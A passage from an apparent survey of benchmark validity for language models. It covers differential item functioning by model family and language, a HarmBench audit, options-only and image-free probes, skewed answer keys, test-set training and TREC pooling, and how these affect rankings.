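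| Benchmark | Items | Near ties | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

In each of the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed more near ties than any of the 1,000 random subsets did. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the closely tied pairs of models from different families changed order. The overall rankings changed little. Kendall's tau between the full and the low-DIF rankings was 0.900 to 0.948, and 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs changed order.

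Most of these reversals are not established, because Zheng and Yang counted every change of sign, including those within sampling noise. If two models disagree on 20% of items, the standard error of their gap is about 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 points on WinoGrande. A gap of less than one point on WinoGrande is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and random subsets reverse a third of such pairs. The evidence is the number of reversals beyond what random subsets produce. It applies to the pairs as a group and doesn't identify which pairs the full benchmark ranks wrongly.

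The effect extends beyond near ties. When Zheng and Yang included all cross-family pairs up to five points apart, low-DIF scoring reversed 23.6% of them on MMLU-Pro, against 4.5% for random subsets. On HellaSwag the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%. On WinoGrande the rates were still about the same (10.6% and 10.3%), so noise in its near ties probably does not fully explain the null result.

Part of the effect is unrelated to differences between families. Near ties between two models of the same family also reversed more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones, by 10.2 to 10.5 points on the four benchmarks. For pairs from different families, this excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Weaker discrimination between strong and weak models does not explain the effect either, since an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when the low-DIF items were compared with random subsets of similar discrimination.

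No model family consistently scored higher on low-DIF items than on the full benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.04 points higher on the low-DIF items of MMLU but 0.51 points lower on those of HellaSwag. Llama models scored 1.48 points lower on HellaSwag's low-DIF items and 0.14 points higher on WinoGrande's. These results don't support a claim that benchmarks in general favour any one family.

The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst estimates ability. The main analysis used a fast approximation to multidimensional IRT. When Zheng and Yang fitted the abilities directly, the excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH, though it remained clear on all four benchmarks. They can claim at most that the ranking of nearly tied models often depends on which half of the items one uses.

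The low-DIF half may not be the fairer one either. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 points on a full benchmark but trails by 1 point on the low-DIF half. If the two halves are weighted equally, A must lead by 1.8 points on the other half, and the low-DIF half could equally be the unrepresentative one. Zheng and Yang replaced the low-DIF items with partners from the discarded half, which reversed 43.0% of the near ties on MMLU, slightly more than the low-DIF items did.

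Yiqing Liu had already studied two of these families in *Benchmark items as measurement instruments* (2026), a Stanford course project. According to Zheng and Yang, Liu selected BBH items by their DIF and found that the selection changed the gap between Llama and Qwen models that were not used to choose the items. Liu compared groups of models rather than individual near ties. The project also had no matched random subsets, so some of the change may come from using fewer items.

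### A flawed item or a second ability

Suppose model families X and Y have the same total score, but X is better at arithmetic and Y at reading. Among models matched on the total, every arithmetic item favours X and every reading item favours Y. None of the items is flawed. They measure two abilities, which the matching score combines. The tutorial on DIF therefore describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for item bias.

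*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HarmBench, a safety benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The audit used 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items, taken from the public leaderboard HELM Safety. Two AI judges had graded each response, and the audit counted a pass only if both gave full marks. The comparison between developers included only those with at least eight models, which left 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

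Stewart and colleagues put the models into three bands by overall refusal ability and ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on every item. To set the flagging threshold, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which no item had DIF and noted the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real item only if its result was more extreme than 95% of those. The test flagged 13 of the 398 items, and a logistic check flagged 17.

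HarmBench contains three kinds of item: 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 are requests for protected text such as song lyrics or book passages. When Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each kind and matched the models on that, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged only 1 item and the logistic check flagged 2. When they matched within seven subject areas, the counts were 2 and 5, and all but one of these flags were on items about cybercrime.

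One ability seems too few to explain the responses. The audit fitted IRT models to 80% of them and predicted the rest. The best single-ability IRT model gave the actual outcomes a typical (geometric mean) probability of 72%, while the three-ability model gave them 77%. Refusing direct requests and refusing requests set within a scenario correlated at 0.785, but refusing to reproduce protected text correlated with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603. A model that can't recall a song passes without refusing, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that these correlations are lower because such items depend largely on whether the model memorised the text.

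So most of the 13 flags may reflect real differences in what the developers' models do, which a single score doesn't show. But the narrower matching could also have hidden a bias. If all 100 copyright items unfairly helped one developer, its models would get higher copyright ability estimates and no single item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the missing flags as proof that the developers are equal.

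The audit counts flagged items but does not rerank the models. The 13 flagged items make up 3.3% of the test, so they could change a pass rate by at most 3.3 points, even if they all favoured the same developer as strongly as possible. A change of that size could reverse the order of two models with close scores. Items with DIF too small to flag could add to the effect or offset it.

Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open ones. The closed models had a mean score of 0.776 and the open ones 0.507, yet they flagged no items under any matching. As in the example of the 72 and 48 right answers, a very large gap in average score doesn't imply DIF.

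Zheng and Yang address the problem of a second ability by adjusting for up to 128 abilities before looking for family effects, but they concede that some differences in ability may remain. In five of their ten fits, the largest number of abilities they could try predicted the held-out answers best, although they chose a smaller number that did nearly as well. They also tried to swap low-DIF items for others that draw on the same mix of abilities. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, close matches existed for less than 0.3% of the items by weight, so they could not settle the question with these benchmarks.

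Adjusting for too few abilities makes real skill look like bias, but adjusting for too many can hide bias, because the procedure picks up any pattern on which models differ, whether or not it reflects an ability. On BBH, for instance, the LSIRM study found that items on which models behave alike often share the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". If one model family tends to answer "No", an analysis with 128 dimensions may treat that tendency as another ability and remove it from the estimated DIF.

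Someone therefore has to read the items. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use response patterns to find questions that may be invalid, such as those with a wrong answer key, then have experts review them. Their method assumes that a single ability underlies the scores, so it could also flag a sound question about an unusual skill. For a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, subject experts in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* examined the items on which six chatbots did unusually well or badly compared with human learners.

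Zheng and Yang had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, label 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items for ten kinds of content, including code, wordplay and factual knowledge. The models were not told which items were high-DIF. No kind of content was reliably more or less common among the high-DIF items. The items do have something in common, because the family effects in one half of the owners partly predicted those in the other half. If DIF were random, 20% of the items in the top fifth for one half would also be in the top fifth for the other. The actual overlap was 31.5% to 38.5%. The cause could be the families' training data, the format of the items, or the builders' use of one family's errors to select them, and the response matrix is not enough to determine which.

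### The same item in another language

DIF analysis works for any grouping of the responses. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared languages instead of model families. They tested about 100 open models on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 of its questions in 7 languages).

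Some languages are harder for the models overall, which is not differential item functioning (DIF). To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to put the difficulties in English and the other language on a common scale. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in the other language than expected from the anchors, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%.

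On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF relative to English. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). Among flagged items, the chance of a right answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points, for example from 50% to either 88% or 12%.

The choice of anchors affects these percentages. Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the items as anchors and tested the rest. The flagged items make up about 36% of all items in MGSM and 24% in MMLU, if the anchors have no DIF. They also used the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the other items, so an item that looks stable by chance can become an anchor.

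A harder translation distorts the comparison between models only if it hurts some of them more than others, for instance those with less Swahili in their training data. Dhar and colleagues did not test for that directly, but they did use difficulty estimates from one language to select half of the items, and then ranked models in another language on that half. For models that had not contributed to the estimates, this ranking had a median rank correlation with the full test in the second language of 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on MMLU. Translation can therefore change the difficulty of many items while the ranking stays broadly the same, although, as in the study of near ties, a high correlation is little evidence that closely matched models are in the right order.

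For a multilingual leaderboard, such a test is useful for finding individual translations that need checking. In the average MMLU translation, nearly a third of the tested items showed a significant shift but the rest did not, so discarding a whole language would be an overreaction.

### Few models, many of them related

Benchmarks tend to have many more items than models, whereas school exams usually have many more pupils than questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI lists a response matrix for MMLU-Pro with 48 models and 12,257 items, and one for SWE-bench with 134 systems and 500 tasks. Splitting 48 models across five families and two ability bands would leave about five in each cell of a Mantel-Haenszel table, compared with 50 in the worked example.

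Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated responses based on six benchmarks to test how well the standard methods work. They point to problems with the small number of models and with abilities that cluster, as happens when many entries are versions of a few base models. Zheng and Yang cite this work as evidence that conventional estimates can be unreliable under these conditions.

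Related models also make the usual error bars too narrow. Suppose the 50 X models in the low band are five models with ten near-identical copies each. Then 30 right answers out of 50 may amount to 3 out of 5, which is too few to support a conclusion. The Mantel-Haenszel calculation treats the 50 answers as independent.

Of these studies, the HarmBench audit is the most exposed to both problems. It splits eleven Anthropic models into three ability bands, an average of fewer than four per band, so the test can detect only very large differences. Stewart and colleagues chose simple tests because they doubted that so few models could support separate IRT estimates for each developer. They also warn that models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the number of flags. Their simulated threshold doesn't correct for this, because simulated models of equal ability have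 nothing else in common.

Dhar and colleagues had about 100 language models for each language. They tested only difficulty for DIF, arguing that testing guessing rates would need far more responses per item and that discrimination varied too much between languages to yield anchors. When they fitted the more complex IRT models separately to each half of the language models, the estimates agreed well within a language. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so item difficulties may differ for larger ones.

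Zheng and Yang have a much larger sample, with thousands of models, but most are variants of a few base models. They kept at most five per owner and family when estimating DIF and only one when ranking. Keeping all of an owner's models in one half prevents a single prolific uploader from producing the agreement between the halves, but the halves still aren't independent, because different owners often start from the same base model. OpenBuddy and Smaug, for example, both built on Llama 3 70B. The agreement may therefore come from a handful of base models, and different items could favour a new Llama generation.

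The family labels also have weaknesses. The developer of each model is known in the HarmBench audit, and the language of each item is known in the language study, but Zheng and Yang had to infer each model's family from its name. They labelled a model Qwen if its name contained "qwen", for example, and excluded models whose names matched no family or more than one. A Llama model trained on Qwen's outputs but named only after Llama is therefore labelled Llama.

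As a check, Zheng and Yang removed models whose names indicated merging, distillation or certain kinds of tuning. The excess of reversed near ties was still between 17.9 and 28.1 points on the four benchmarks that had shown it. It also remained when they left out each of the five families in turn, falling furthest on HellaSwag, from 19.5 to 10.0 points without the Mistral models. WinoGrande showed a significant excess in only one of the checks, 6.4 points when they left out the Mistral models.

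## Probe experiments: cues that give the answer away and skewed answer keys

A response matrix can show that some items favour certain models, but not why. Probe experiments test one possible cause at a time by changing the models' input or the scoring and running the test again. The most common probe is the partial-input test, in which a model answers items with an essential part removed. If it still does much better than chance, the remaining parts contain cues to the answers, or the model has seen the items before.

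Such cues distort a comparison only if some models gain more from them than others, so a high partial-input score shows only that the comparison may be distorted. To learn whether the cues changed the ranking, researchers have to remove the items that contain them and rank the models again, but many studies report only how far the scores fell.

### Answering without the question

The method became well known through natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis sentence. In 2018, two groups, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. The classifiers scored much higher than they would have by always choosing the most common label, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers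 Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Gururangan's group then used such a classifier to split the test sets into an easy and a hard part.

For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to hide the question and show only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option this way. They used a benchmark's training data or, where none existed, half of the test, and scored the model on held-out items.

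| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Repairs can make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make MMLU harder to guess, and the classifier's lead over chance rose from 14 to 31 points. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to reduce this problem.

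These scores show what a model could learn from the options, but the models being tested may have learned less. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question also doesn't have to rely on such cues. Chandak and colleagues did find that the rankings of several models changed significantly when they hid the options, had the models write their own answers and used another model to check these against the correct answers. But recalling an answer is a different task from recognising it, so the cues may account for only part of that change.

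In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models without any extra training and found that some benefited more than others from cues in the answer options. On HellaSwag, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% from the options alone and 89.2% with the question. On CMMLU, a Chinese exam, the small MiniCPM3-4B scored much lower than LLaMA-3-70B when both were given the question, but higher when both saw only the options.

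To find the cause, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, which made almost no difference, so a preference for certain positions was not responsible. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%, which suggests that it partly recognised the original set of options. They also trained LLaMA-3-8B on the test items of 15 CMMLU subjects. Its accuracy from the options alone rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others. They conclude that the main cause is contamination, meaning that test items were in the models' training data. The training experiment shows that contamination can have this effect, but it does not measure how contaminated the released models were. Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because Chandak's classifier improved on items it had not trained on.

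Cao and colleagues also pruned the benchmarks by removing every item flagged for any of the 17 models. They shuffled each item's options four times and flagged the item if a model picked the correct option at least twice without seeing the question. They discuss only the fall in scores, but the ranking changed too. On HellaSwag, Qwen2-7B fell from fourth place to tenth, and InternLM-2.5-7B overtook Qwen2-72B for first. On MMLU, the top three models kept their ranks, and no model moved more than three places.

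This pruning removes items too indiscriminately to show which ranking is right. A model guessing at random among four options gets at least two of four attempts right 26% of the time, so the filter flags many items by chance. Cao and colleagues left out one benchmark, C-Eval, because so few of its items remained. The filter also uses the answers of the models being ranked, and it removes items that a model can guess from the options alone, even if the model would have answered them properly when shown the question.

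### Answering without the image

Tests of visual understanding allow a similar probe, in which the model gets the question and options but no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four frontier models of the time on six such benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

Such ratios exaggerate, because a model that guesses blindly also gets some answers right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance first:

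share retained = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its score when the images were removed. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that ratio to 45%. This correction can also reveal differences between benchmarks with similar uncorrected ratios. For one small model, the uncorrected ratios on the visual benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse were 83% and 85%, but the corrected ratios were 27% and 66%.

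Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. They compared the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
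| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Neither reversal is established, because the new leads are only 1.1 and 2.0 points. If two models disagree on 20% of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores on about 500 questions is 2 points. The reversals also favor different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark and GPT-5.1 on the other.

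Luck also affects this filter. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so the filter would discard more than half of a test that had no cues. On the filtered version of MicroVQA, which has up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five. The remaining questions are evidently an unusual set that the models tend to get wrong even with the image.

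The wording of the prompt also affects scores without images. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. Some models refuse to answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found that 67.5% of GPT-5 nano's responses without images contained no usable answer, compared with 1.1% for the open model Ristretto-3B. A low score without images may therefore reflect caution rather than a well-made test, and a filter based on such scores will miss some questions that a cautious model could have guessed.

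Degtiarev and colleagues offer a better way to allow for luck. They audited MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 20.2% of its 1,500 questions, the average accuracy of three models was the same with and without the image. When the researchers randomly reassigned the image-free results to other questions, the figure was still 17.0%, so only the difference of 3.2 points is evidence of a problem. That difference came mainly from mathematics and science, where models may be able to use general knowledge instead of the image. The researchers did not re-rank the models with the questions removed.

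A carefully written test can largely avoid giving answers away, even to a very strong model. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% without the images and videos. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 in all three, so most of these passes were lucky guesses.

### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues wanted to know what a model could learn to guess from patterns in a benchmark, beyond what image-free tests show it can already guess. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from indoor videos, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which tests similar skills on single images, 64 questions ask whether books are closer than another object, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

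The method splits a benchmark into five folds. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions and correct answers in four folds and then answers the fifth. After five rounds, one for each fold, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct option for a multiple-choice question, and depends on how close the estimate is to the correct answer for a numerical one. Comparing these scores with the same model's scores before training separates what the model could already answer from what it learned from the benchmark.

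| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

On CV-Bench, the trained model scores about 18 points above the 41.8 expected from uniform guessing. The gain on VSI-Bench was still 17.0 points when all questions about a room were in the same fold, so recognising the same rooms does not fully explain it.

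Most questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from program templates, which developers can also use to make training data. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions generated this way from other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. This creates a differential bias, since a developer with such data could gain many points over a rival without much improvement in how its model uses video.

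To reduce this advantage, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question, based on statistics of the correct answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The result, VSI-Bench-Debiased, has 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. An automatic version, which repeatedly removes the most guessable questions of each type and rescores the rest, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

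Brown and colleagues do not discuss whether the ranking changed, but they list the scores of seven models on both versions. With video, InternVL3-9B rises from fifth place to third. It trailed InternVL2.5-26B by 1.7 points on the original and leads it by 3.1 on the debiased version. The other five models stay in the same order. Guessable questions may have lowered InternVL3-9B's rank on the original, but the filters also changed the mix of questions, which can reorder models even if no question is faulty. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

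As a control, Brown and colleagues pruned MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, because training had not helped Qwen2-7B on it. They removed the 100 questions with the largest gains from training. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap between scores with and without images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random removal. We would expect this if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but the control is weak because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased. The gap might not have responded to pruning even if MMMU had such patterns.

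MMMU contains guessable questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, apparently from general knowledge. Training a small probe model on the test set can't reveal such questions if the model lacks that knowledge.

### When a model works out the missing question

A model answering an item correctly without being given the question doesn't prove that the item is flawed. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow shortcut. But it might also infer that the question is probably about recycling and that only the can is recyclable, which requires the same knowledge as answering with the question.

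Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that reasoning models given only the answer options often reason about them instead of relying on shallow cues. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer. Models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was correct and 9% if it was wrong. Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers.

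The traces are useful but limited evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one of three checks by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. But a consistent explanation can be a rationalisation, and a model that remembered an item from its training data could seem to infer the question accurately. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but the study could not rule out leakage. It also did not test whether removing items would change the models' ranking.

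*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) tests for this distinction. It gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options and has each model choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. BenchMarker flags an item only if the models find the correct answer but not the question. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of the cases they checked.

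The team then ranked ten models on 12 benchmarks with and without the flagged items. Removing items with shortcuts didn't change the order, even though the top two models were only 0.4 points apart. Neither did removing items the team had found online, which it took as a sign of contamination. These results are the most direct evidence on whether cues in the options distort a ranking, but the models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, so most pairs were too far apart for removing a few items to change their order.

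Badly written items had more effect. BenchMarker also checks items against 19 rules that educators use, such as avoiding vague wording and implausible wrong options. Removing items that broke two or more rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random would not explain changes this large. But Gemini models had judged whether items broke 12 of the 19 rules, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging seven. If models tend to rate items as clear when they can answer them, this choice of judges could have helped Gemini.

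### Skewed answer keys

A model can also gain points from a skewed answer key, even if the items contain no cues. In BBH's yes-or-no Navigation task, the correct answer is "No" for 145 of the 250 items, so a model that always answers "No" would score 58%.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* found models that behave much like this. On Web of Lies, another yes-or-no task, BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, so they scored 48.8% and 51.2%. Neither model shows any ability to do the task, and the 2.4-point gap exists only because the answer key has six more "No" items than "Yes" items.

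To measure such tendencies across 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items, the study extends the Rasch model with two terms:

log-odds of a right answer = ability + easiness − distance + answer tendency.

The distance comes from a map on which the fitting procedure places every model and every item. The closer a model is to an item, the more likely it is to answer correctly, other things being equal. Each model also has a separate answer tendency for each of 41 correct answers, such as "Yes", "B" or "8". Suppose the other terms add up to 0, which gives a model a 50% chance on an item before its answer tendency is added. If its tendency is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", its chance is 73% when the correct answer is "Yes" and 27% when it is "No".

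The study ranked the models by their fitted scores, then subtracted each model's average answer tendency and ranked them again, leaving all other estimates unchanged.

| Model | Right answers | Average tendency | Rank with it | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Phi-3-mini | 3,253 | +0.838 | 396 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3,239 | −1.302 | 344 | 97 |
| QwQ-LCoT1-Merged | 3,148 | −0.076 | 438 | 441 |

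The first two models differ by only 14 right answers, yet one falls 418 places and the other rises 247. These are extreme examples, since the median model moved 61 places. Scores across the ranking are also so close together that a small change can move a model many places. Before the adjustment, these two models were 52 places apart, although their accuracies differed by only 0.24 percentage points.

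The size of the moves also depends on how the analyst sets the zero point. The study makes each model's 41 tendencies average to zero, counting every answer equally. But 17 of the 41 answers are numbers that occur only in one counting task, which has 250 items. That task has 41% of the weight in setting the zero point but makes up 4% of the items. DeepSeek got 61% of the counting items right and Phi 39%, which probably explains part of their moves. Weighting each answer by its number of items would make every model's average tendency zero, and no model would move.

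When the study instead estimated a separate tendency for each combination of task and answer, the median move fell to 22 places. Phi then ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th without the tendencies. The study doesn't claim that any of these rankings is the correct one, and says the choice between them depends on what the evaluation is for.

A model's apparent preference for certain answers also depends on how the evaluator reads its choice. Many evaluations don't ask the model to write an answer. They compute how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each candidate answer and count the likeliest as its choice. The LSIRM study compared three versions of this procedure on 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. If the question is which animal is a mammal, the evaluator can

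- list the animals without letters and compare the likelihood of their names;
- list them with the letters A to D and still compare the names;
- list them with letters and compare only the letters.

The last two versions use the same prompt, but items with the same correct answer were closer together on the map when the evaluator compared letters. This suggests that comparing letters makes a model's results depend more on which letter is correct. When the study changed the letters and left the options in place, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time, so they were not simply choosing a favourite letter. They may have been following the option's content or its position, which this experiment can't separate.

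Subtracting the letter tendencies moved the ranking of the 17 models further from the ranking they had without letters. The correlation between the letter-scored ranking and the ranking without letters was 0.98 before the adjustment and 0.88 after it. An evaluator who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on letters would do better to score the text of the options than to correct the letter scores afterwards.

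## Rebuilt test sets: items chosen with the outputs of the models compared

In several of the studies above, researchers removed the items that certain models could guess and then ranked the same models on the rest. Benchmark builders often use model outputs in a similar way to choose items before release, and the same models may later be ranked on those items. To find out whether this favours any model, researchers rebuild the test set using the outputs of different models and compare the rankings. The method comes from search evaluation, where researchers have used the outputs of competing systems to build tests for decades.

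### Pooling in search evaluation

To score a search system, evaluators need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody can read half a million documents for every query, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, introduced pooling. Each contributing system ranks the documents for a query, and assessors judge only those that at least one of these systems ranked near the top, while all other documents count as irrelevant.

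This can penalise systems that didn't contribute. Suppose a new system returns ten documents, six of them relevant, but the assessors never saw two of the six. Its measured precision is 40%. A contributing system that returned ten documents, five of them relevant and all five judged, scores 50% and ranks above it.

The leave-one-contributor-out test estimates this penalty. The analyst takes the relevant documents that only one contributor found, counts them as irrelevant and rescores that contributor as if it were new. If that contributor's score hardly changes, the collection is probably fair to new systems. But the test uses only systems that existed when the collection was built, so it can't show what a new kind of system would have found.

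Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, checked this on TREC-8, a 1999 collection with about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. They ran three neural systems and two keyword systems on it, then pooled the top 50 documents from these with those from 52 old entries that had not contributed to the 1999 pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before and found only 158 of them relevant. Adding these judgments barely changed the ranking of all 134 entries on the main metric. The new and original rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.993, meaning that about 30 of roughly 8,900 pairs changed order.

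The neural systems were not strong, and two of the three scored below a standard keyword method. Voorhees and colleagues concede that better-adapted versions might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Results on single queries were also less stable than the average across queries. On one query, adding four new relevant documents to the 28 already known moved a neural system up 53 places, although its score rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

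TREC-8 had an unusually deep and varied pool, with the top 100 documents from each of 71 entries, including manual entries in which people had steered the search. In a further test, Voorhees and colleagues removed the 1,131 relevant documents, out of 4,728, that only manual entries had contributed. New pools without any manual entries recovered fewer than 100 of them, yet tau stayed at 0.98. The automatic systems had not found the lost documents either, so the removal did little harm to their scores, and the manual entries led by enough to stay ahead. A collection can miss a fifth of the relevant documents and still rank systems well, provided the omission doesn't hurt some systems much more than others.

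### When the pool is narrow

A smaller, less varied pool can do much worse. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues tested this in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), using entries from a 2019 TREC evaluation with 43 queries. They built some pools from the top ten documents of about half of the traditional systems, and others from the top ten of about half of the neural systems. For each pool, they ranked the systems that had not contributed to it and compared that ranking with the one from the full pool. The table gives Kendall's tau for the neural systems, averaged over ten random pools. The NDCG@10 metric gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten.

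| Task and metric | Pool of traditional systems | Pool of neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, NDCG@10 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Passages, NDCG@10 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Documents, reciprocal rank | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Passages, reciprocal rank | 0.00 | 0.81 |

On reciprocal rank, the traditional pools ranked the neural systems in an order unrelated to the full pool's. This is partly because each task had 11 traditional entries but 26 or 27 neural ones, so a pool built from half of the traditional entries was much smaller. On both tasks, the neural pools ranked even unseen traditional systems more accurately than the traditional pools did. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more varied traditional pools might have been more reliable.

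*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-out test on 11 search systems from six families, with GPT-4.1 judging relevance. Five families are built on different embedding models, which search by comparing numerical representations of texts, and the sixth is plain keyword search. For each family in turn, the researchers treated as irrelevant the documents that only that family had found.

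| Collection | Pairs that changed order | Largest loss in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
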